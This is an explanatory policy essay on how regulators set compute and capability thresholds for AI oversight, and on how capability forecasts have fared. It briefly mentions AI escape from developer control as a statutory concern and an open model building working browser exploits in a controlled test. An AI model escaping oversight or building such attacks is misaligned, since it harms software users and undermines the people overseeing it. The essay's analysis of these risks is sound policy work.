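# How regulators should treat disputed capability forecasts when setting AI oversight thresholds

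## What an oversight threshold is and where the current numbers came from

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) require the developers of a few models to take on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a public office. An oversight threshold is the line that separates these models from the rest. In the European Union (EU) and the three American states that have passed such laws, the main threshold is an amount of computation, meaning the arithmetic that computers perform to train a model.

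Regulators have to set a threshold before many of the models it will cover have been built. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The duties tied to that threshold began on 2 August 2025, nearly twenty months later, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the computation used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in twenty months. The negotiators therefore had to guess how large future models would be and how dangerous a model of a given size would be. A threshold that is too low covers harmless models (overcoverage), and one that is too high misses dangerous models (undercoverage).

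### What the numbers count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

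According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 AI chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would therefore need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

A compute threshold is an oversight threshold stated as an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is stated as something that testing shows a model can do, such as giving a user expert-level help with a biological weapon. The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time, so it moves while a number set in a statute stays fixed.

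A threshold based on computation needs a rule about which computation to include. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then refine it with methods such as fine-tuning, which trains it on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pre-training alone. They found that fine-tuning usually came to about 1 percent of the pre-training total, and that a full count would be hard to keep because many different companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Lawmakers chose a wider count. The American state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the AI Act adds the computation used to generate artificial training data. The wider count is harder to keep, but developers gain nothing under it by shifting work from pre-training to later stages.

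### What happens when a model crosses the line

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". That developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer can dispute only the operation count, so proving the model harmless does not remove these duties. A model just under the threshold is not covered, however dangerous it may be.

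The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Article 51* creates a rebuttable presumption that a model belongs in that class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may include arguments that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission rejects arguments that fall short. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. A badly chosen threshold therefore does less damage in the EU than in California, because officials can correct for it one model at a time. However, this gives officials more discretion and leads to more disputes over individual models.

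A threshold could also be a limit that no one may cross. None of the four laws in the table below contains one, but proposals exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for an upper limit above which nobody could develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions, such as for an international safety consortium or a developer with strong evidence that its model is safe. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed goes a small way in this direction. It prohibits large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer can meet this condition by filing the statement and paying a fee, so in practice it is one more duty.

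The harm from a wrong forecast depends on which of these effects the law attaches to the threshold. Requiring reports on a harmless model wastes some staff time, whereas banning it stops the work. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that cruder measures should have less burdensome and more reversible consequences.

### The numbers on the books

New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), match California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

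| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Applies from | Text published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may rebut | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Trigger for duties | 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
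| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Trigger for duties | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Trigger for duties, with yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |

The EU also has a lower threshold of about 10^23 FLOP, from which the Commission's guidelines class a model as general-purpose and so subject to basic documentation duties, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the heavier duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

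In the American laws, many of the duties depend on a developer's revenue. Every frontier developer in California owes the public report and the incident notices. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a "frontier AI framework", a published plan for finding and controlling catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. A revenue test is attractive to regulators because it uses the previous calendar year's figure, so nobody has to forecast it. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and no sales yet owes only the lighter duties. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may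 then require another law.

The New York State Senate's original bill combined the 10^26-operation threshold with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, measured at market prices for rented computing, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from a technology-policy think tank. The bill also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments removed both the cost test and the clause on distilled models. Because computing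 gets cheaper every year, $100 million would have bought more operations over time, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold without a new vote.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The higher number came first, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The 10^26 figure was roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. No general-purpose model had reached it at the time, so the threshold was meant for the next generation. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace the number with a proper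 definition and keep that definition up to date.

President Trump revoked the order on entering office in 2025, but states kept using its threshold of 10^26. California's legislature had already put the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and it used the figure again in SB 53. New York and Illinois followed. In 2023 the threshold was above every existing model. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. By the time California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, the threshold was no longer above every existing model, so the same figure produced a different policy from the executive order's.

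The EU chose 10^25 to catch models that already existed, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra both exceeded it. Whether to regulate the makers of such models at all had been among the most heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The Commission says the number is meant to single out the most advanced models, and estimates that training one that meets it costs tens of millions of euros. Lawmakers described the figure as an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology in recital 111 of the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

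Critics attacked the 10^25 threshold from both sides within four months. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, wrote the day after the deal that it was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had planned for. He reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer, so he had an interest in the answer as well as a good view of the industry. Hacker and Clark could both be right, because Hacker was counting the models over the threshold in December 2023 and Clark was forecasting how many would join them.

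Heim and Koessler explain what each choice of threshold implies. A threshold above the frontier, like the American one in 2023, makes sense if a regulator thinks that no current model is worrying but that the next ones may have abilities nobody can predict. A threshold at the frontier, like the EU's, makes sense if the regulator thinks today's best models may already show warning signs and wants to check developers' assurances. A threshold below the frontier, which in 2024 would have meant 10^24 to 10^25 operations, gives a wide margin of safety but also covers the most models that don't need oversight.

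None of this reasoning produces an exact figure. The Center for Data Innovation complains that the definitions have no strong technical basis, and it is right about the exact numbers, because no experiment has shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than at a third of that. Lawmakers looked at how much compute the largest known models had used, decided whether to include those models, and picked a power of ten. If training compute grows fourfold a year, rounding to the nearest power of ten can shift the date when a rule first applies to a model by as much as ten months.

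### Why lawmakers chose to count computation

Computation appealed to lawmakers mainly because a developer can count it, and can estimate it before training starts. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved chips, so a company knows in advance roughly how many operations it will use. The laws rely on this estimate. In the EU, the two-week notification period starts when a developer learns that its model will meet the threshold, even if training is still under way. California's definition covers a person who has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A regulator can thus ask for strong security during training, before there is anything to test.

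Outsiders can check the figure too, because the company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Because cost rises with computation, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, though they acknowledge that the prices they used are optimistic. According to the California Department of Technology, the state's instructions for the yearly review of its definitions favour tests that are early, simple and open to outside verification.

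The connection between training compute and danger is looser. It rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make fewer prediction errors. Lower error tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each step is less reliable than the one before. Abilities can also appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Whether they are right matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because a weapon recipe that is nearly right is very different from one that works.

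Developers can also make a model more capable without using more computation to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. Improvements made after pre-training can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation would. Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. Some small models are also dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

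Heim and Koessler concede most of this and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter for finding the few models that deserve a closer look, which regulators can then judge using tests and risk assessments. EU law already does something similar by requiring online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks, although nobody thinks harm begins at exactly that number. Training compute works as a filter, but it was always a weak measure of danger and gets weaker as developers find more ways to achieve the same ability.

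### Why capability thresholds also need forecasts

The natural remedy is to regulate what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct a federal testing centre to write a capability-based definition, and SB 53 already requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds. Their frameworks must describe how they define and assess the point at which a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute specifies the outcomes of concern, including expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes committed without human supervision, and escape from the developer's control. The companies choose the tests and the pass marks.

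A company has to write those tests before any model has the capabilities they are meant to detect, so it can't check them against a dangerous model. It must predict which laboratory tasks would reveal a real ability to help build a weapon, and decide what score should trigger precautions. If it picks the wrong tasks, a model can cross the threshold unnoticed. The legal definition also depends on prediction, since SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable".

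Capability tests also have a timing problem. They need a trained model, so their results come too late to decide how well the developer should have protected the model during training. The results can then become outdated, because a model that fails a dangerous task in March may pass it in September with better tools or more fine-tuning. A careful developer therefore sets the threshold below the capability level it fears. How far below depends on how much the model will improve after the test, which the developer can only forecast.

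## The forecasts behind the numbers and how they have turned out

Setting a compute threshold requires four forecasts: how many models will exceed it, how capable a model of that size will be, when models will gain a dangerous capability, and how much harm would follow. Disputes about thresholds get muddled when the two sides are arguing about different forecasts. For example, compatible forecasts can lead one expert to want a higher threshold, because 10^26 operations will soon cover a hundred models, and another to want a lower one, because much smaller models will soon be dangerous.

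The evidence also becomes available at very different times. AI companies already have the records needed to count the models, but nobody can observe the harm from a catastrophe before it happens.

### How many models will cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the number of models above each threshold up to the end of 2028. They started from the total computation available for AI, which they assumed would grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth that historical data suggested and the 3.4-fold growth that another analyst expected, with three times the weight on the slower rate. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running finished models and experiments.

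Next they divided the training share among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band used about 9 percent. This pattern had held fairly steadily since 2017, so they projected it forward. They then drew imaginary models from each band until its compute ran out, counted the ones above each threshold, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The most uncertain input was the share of training compute that goes to the single largest model, which had ranged from about 10 to 46 percent. At most two developers can train a model that size if the share is 50 percent, but up to twenty can if it is 5 percent.

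Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) approached the same problem by first projecting the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, expected this to grow 4.6-fold a year as companies bought more and better chips and trained for longer. It then estimated how many other models developers would train each year and how far their compute would fall below that of the largest.

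| Models above the threshold by | Kumar and Manning, 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, 10^26 | Epoch AI, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |
| End of 2029 | not given | not given | 235 (61–528) |

The main figures are medians. The ranges in Kumar and Manning's columns are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's run from a low scenario to a high one. In the low scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest computing cluster, and three models a year come near the frontier. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come near the frontier.

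A relative threshold, defined by distance from the frontier, gives a much flatter yearly count. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to cross it through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. But they expect the number of new models crossing their fixed thresholds to rise every year. Based on their median forecasts, about 48 models would cross 10^25 in 2028 alone, and about 34 would cross 10^26.

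The two projections agree closely for the end of 2026, but this is weaker support than it appears, because both use the same Epoch database and both have the largest training runs growing much as they did before. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. However, they had fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023, so they were partly testing it on the data used to fit it. Epoch ran a harder test by fitting its model to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions missed by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average miss was 8.5.

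Early counts were in line with the projections. Epoch AI has listed 33 public models above 10^25 operations, with releases up to about mid-2025, and 22 more that it thinks fall short but can't rule out. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year started at 32. But Epoch labels only nine of its 33 estimates "high-precision" and labels ten "speculative". When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. On models with known compute, that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

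Public data have since become scarce. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the models tracked have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have one. Existing estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Epoch AI has also tightened its definition of a notable model, for instance by raising its citation requirement from 1,000 to 5,000, so a new count would not measure quite what the 2025 projections predicted. Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can say whether the number of models that have passed 10^26 is 24, 30 or far lower.

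Kumar and Manning used a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the computation spent on AI, which can be checked against growth in computing capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Computation spent on AI can grow faster than capacity, because companies can also put a larger share of their chips to work on AI. If it grew only as fast as capacity, after four years it would be about 2.4 times lower than Kumar and Manning's rate implies, which would push the counts towards the lower end of the ranges.

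Even a perfect count of models would differ from the number a law covers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules don't cover models released only in China, may not cover image and video generators, and may cover companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch counts a base model and its later refinements as one model, but under the EU guidelines a modified model counts separately if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

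The forecast of the number of models is still the easiest of the four to settle. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their training totals by the end of the day, because they already need them for regulatory reporting. A regulator needn't wait for publication, since the EU's notification duty already gives the Commission figures for models above its threshold.

### How much capability a given amount of compute buys

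In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. This disclosure is hard to reconcile with the projections. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training done after pre-training. Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and now thinks that several of those models fell below 10^26.

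Both projections had pointed to overcoverage, with dozens of models accumulating above the threshold, but McCandlish's statement suggests undercoverage at 10^26. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no public report in California, however well it performs. The law still covers Anthropic as a "frontier developer" if even one of its models exceeds the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models. The statement concerns only one company and gives no figures for individual models. Still, Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, and a 10^26 threshold that misses many of them is not working as intended.

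Better training methods probably explain much of this. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* operations *t* years from now will match a run of *C* × *g*^*t* operations today. Epoch cites estimates of *g* from 1.8 to 5.3. President Biden's order set the 10^26 line in October 2023. To mark the same level of capability three years later, the line would have had to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 on the low estimate, or about 7 × 10^23 on the high one. These figures differ by a factor of 25, and the lower one is well below the EU's threshold.

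A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to oversee a constant number of models, but keep lowering it to oversee every model above a constant level of capability. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, keeping the number of models constant means raising the threshold tenfold every eighteen months. Epoch left algorithmic progress out of its projection because there is little evidence on whether better algorithms lead companies to increase or reduce their spending on computing.

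The rate of improvement can also jump. Loss, a standard measure of progress in pre-training, shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated the next year's progress. Without knowing how much compute went into each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

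Loss also leaves out the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. American laws do count the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but those operations raise capability at a different rate from pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

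Distillation weakens the link in another way. A small model's training total excludes the computation used to train the large model it imitates, so the number of capable models can rise while the number above the threshold stays the same. The EU's wider count includes some of that computation because it covers the generation of artificial training data.

Developers can also use computation when someone runs the model, by having it reason at greater length, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work as an agent with tools and a memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations for a model answering in one pass might take only 10^24 if extra computation at the time of use makes up the difference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the true ratio surely varies from task to task. But computation at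 the time of use clearly reduces the training needed for a given capability, and none of the thresholds that Ansari surveyed, in the EU, the United States and Britain, counts it.

This kind of computing is getting cheaper and more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Chips that are serving users aren't training new models. Kumar and Manning allowed for some of this shift when they cut the training share to 30 percent. The analyst whose figures they adapted expected the share to fall to 20 percent by the end of 2027, which would leave fewer models above the threshold and make those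 below it more capable.

To determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces, a regulator would need training compute totals and test results for the same models, from several companies. An agency with the power to demand both could have a usable estimate within months. It would have to repeat the work at least every year, because with *g* anywhere between 1.8 and 5.3, the estimate would quickly become outdated.

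### When a dangerous capability will appear

The best-known measure for forecasting capabilities is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a model tasks that skilled people have also done. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They stood at about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

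If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, though the change of tasks makes that comparison rough. At the slower rate, tenfold growth would take fourteen months. The EU needed nearly twenty months to bring its threshold from a political deal into force, and in twenty months the time horizon would grow at least 27-fold at either rate.

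A regulator can't use this trend to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. METR's tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, and nobody has established how many hours of software work correspond to expert help with a biological weapon. A 50 percent success rate may also be too strict a test for an attacker who can try a hundred times, and too lenient for a long covert operation that a single mistake could end.

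Measurement is becoming harder, as METR warns in its title. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with those people is no longer very informative. For longer tasks, testers must pay experts for days or weeks of work to get a single human completion time. A regulator who ties a threshold to a test therefore has to forecast how long the test will remain useful.

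Because individual tests don't stay useful for long, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into one scale, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. But a high index score doesn't guarantee good work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial in which Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own staff. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

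All of these trends could speed up if AI does more of the research that produces better AI, and experts disagree most about this possibility. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was already writing most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment. Yet in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*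 (2026).

These statements are hard to reconcile. AI may contribute a great deal to each model while the overall pace stays the same, perhaps because each step has become harder and requires the extra help. Or the situation may have changed within weeks. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes with an index and a figure for the share of code changes, whereas the November remark came from an interview. Both come from the company whose progress is in question, and outsiders can't rerun either analysis.

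Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be checked and open-ended ones. Epoch's trial with its own staff's work is consistent with this. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist expects faster progress and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. If he is right, the estimates of *g* above will soon be too low as well.

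Data on this dispute could come fairly quickly. A laboratory can record how much computing and staff time each gain in capability takes, with and without AI help, and a year of such records from several laboratories would narrow the range considerably. The arrival date of a particular dangerous capability, however, can't be settled until a model has the capability and someone runs the right test.

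### How earlier forecasts of AI progress scored

Regulators can consult forecasters' track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument.

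By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four concerned AI, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU (academic questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
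| The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors on AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology. For example, the experts' median forecast was that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Four questions are a small sample, and the errors probably weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

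Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the trend line. The institute warns that simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A regulator should still take the result seriously, because an expert panel costs more than a trend line and was no more accurate in this tournament. Trend lines can also fail without warning, as the jump in OpenAI's loss figures in early 2026 showed.

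The institute's newer project is a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters who answer questions every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The early result doesn't show that the 60 percent forecast was wrong, but spread evenly over fifteen years that forecast comes to about four percentage points a year, so most of the panel evidently expected to wait much longer.

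Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between the panel's experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A regulator who consults a different expert can therefore get a very different forecast, and any one expert will give a wide range.

More recent scorecards mostly find that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Their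 companies raise money on such predictions, so a good record over eighteen months does not justify accepting their next prediction without checking it.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario, which they had helped to write, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At that rate, a step predicted to take twelve months takes sixteen. They were grading their own work, and a different averaging method gave a higher figure. Still, they published precise predictions and reported that they had missed, which few others in this debate have done.

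No single correction fits all of these forecasters. Shifting a panel's median toward faster progress would have made it more accurate over the past four years, but the same adjustment would have made *AI 2027* less accurate. Panels underestimated what AI would be able to do, and if McCandlish's statement holds for other companies, the projected model counts overestimated how many models would need more than 10^26 operations to reach those capabilities. Because of both errors, a fixed 10^26 threshold covers less of the danger than its drafters expected.

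### How much harm the capability would do

Forecasts of harm are much further apart than forecasts of capability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. This gap of more than 160-fold remained even though the groups worked together to find near-term questions that might change their minds.

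The 2022 tournament does not support choosing between such groups by their record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and those also mostly concern events well short of catastrophe.

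Data on lesser harms accumulates sooner. California's incident reports should show over a few years how often frontier models cause serious trouble, and what kind. They won't show the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and several years without one would be consistent with both the 20 percent forecast and the 0.12 percent one.

Harm also depends on conditions outside the model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an openly downloadable model called GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The real-world damage from such a model depends largely on how fast people receive the fixes, so two countries with the same models and the same threshold could suffer very different losses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this kind of social resilience the most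 neglected defence against AI risks. A regulator can measure parts of it now, such as the average delay before a security fix reaches users, without waiting for agreement on the chance of catastrophe.

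## Choosing a number when the forecasts disagree

Before choosing a number, a regulator has to decide whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of danger, which means lowering it over time, or the frontier, which means raising it. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. After three years, developers will need only about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (10^26 divided by 27) to reach the capability that takes 10^26 today. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), they will be 125 times larger by then. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and follows the frontier would then be about 1.25 × 10^28, more than 3,000 times higher than one that follows the danger.

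### Following the danger or following the frontier

Algorithmic efficiency may be improving faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, gives an estimate of about twentyfold, with a range from twofold to 200-fold. After three years at Epoch's best guess, 10^23 operations would achieve what 10^26 achieve now. The same result would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations at the slow end of Epoch's range and fewer than 10^21 at the fast end.

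The estimates differ partly because researchers have so little data. They need models with known training totals and comparable test scores, and often have only a handful of points to fit a line to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got yearly rates from twofold to 400-fold this way, and calls the method quite unreliable. The studies also measure different things. The older threefold estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. MIRI measured how quickly later models matched a level of capability already reached, and included post-training. MIRI's measure is closer to what a regulator needs, because the worry about a fixed threshold is that smaller models will soon do what a large one did first.

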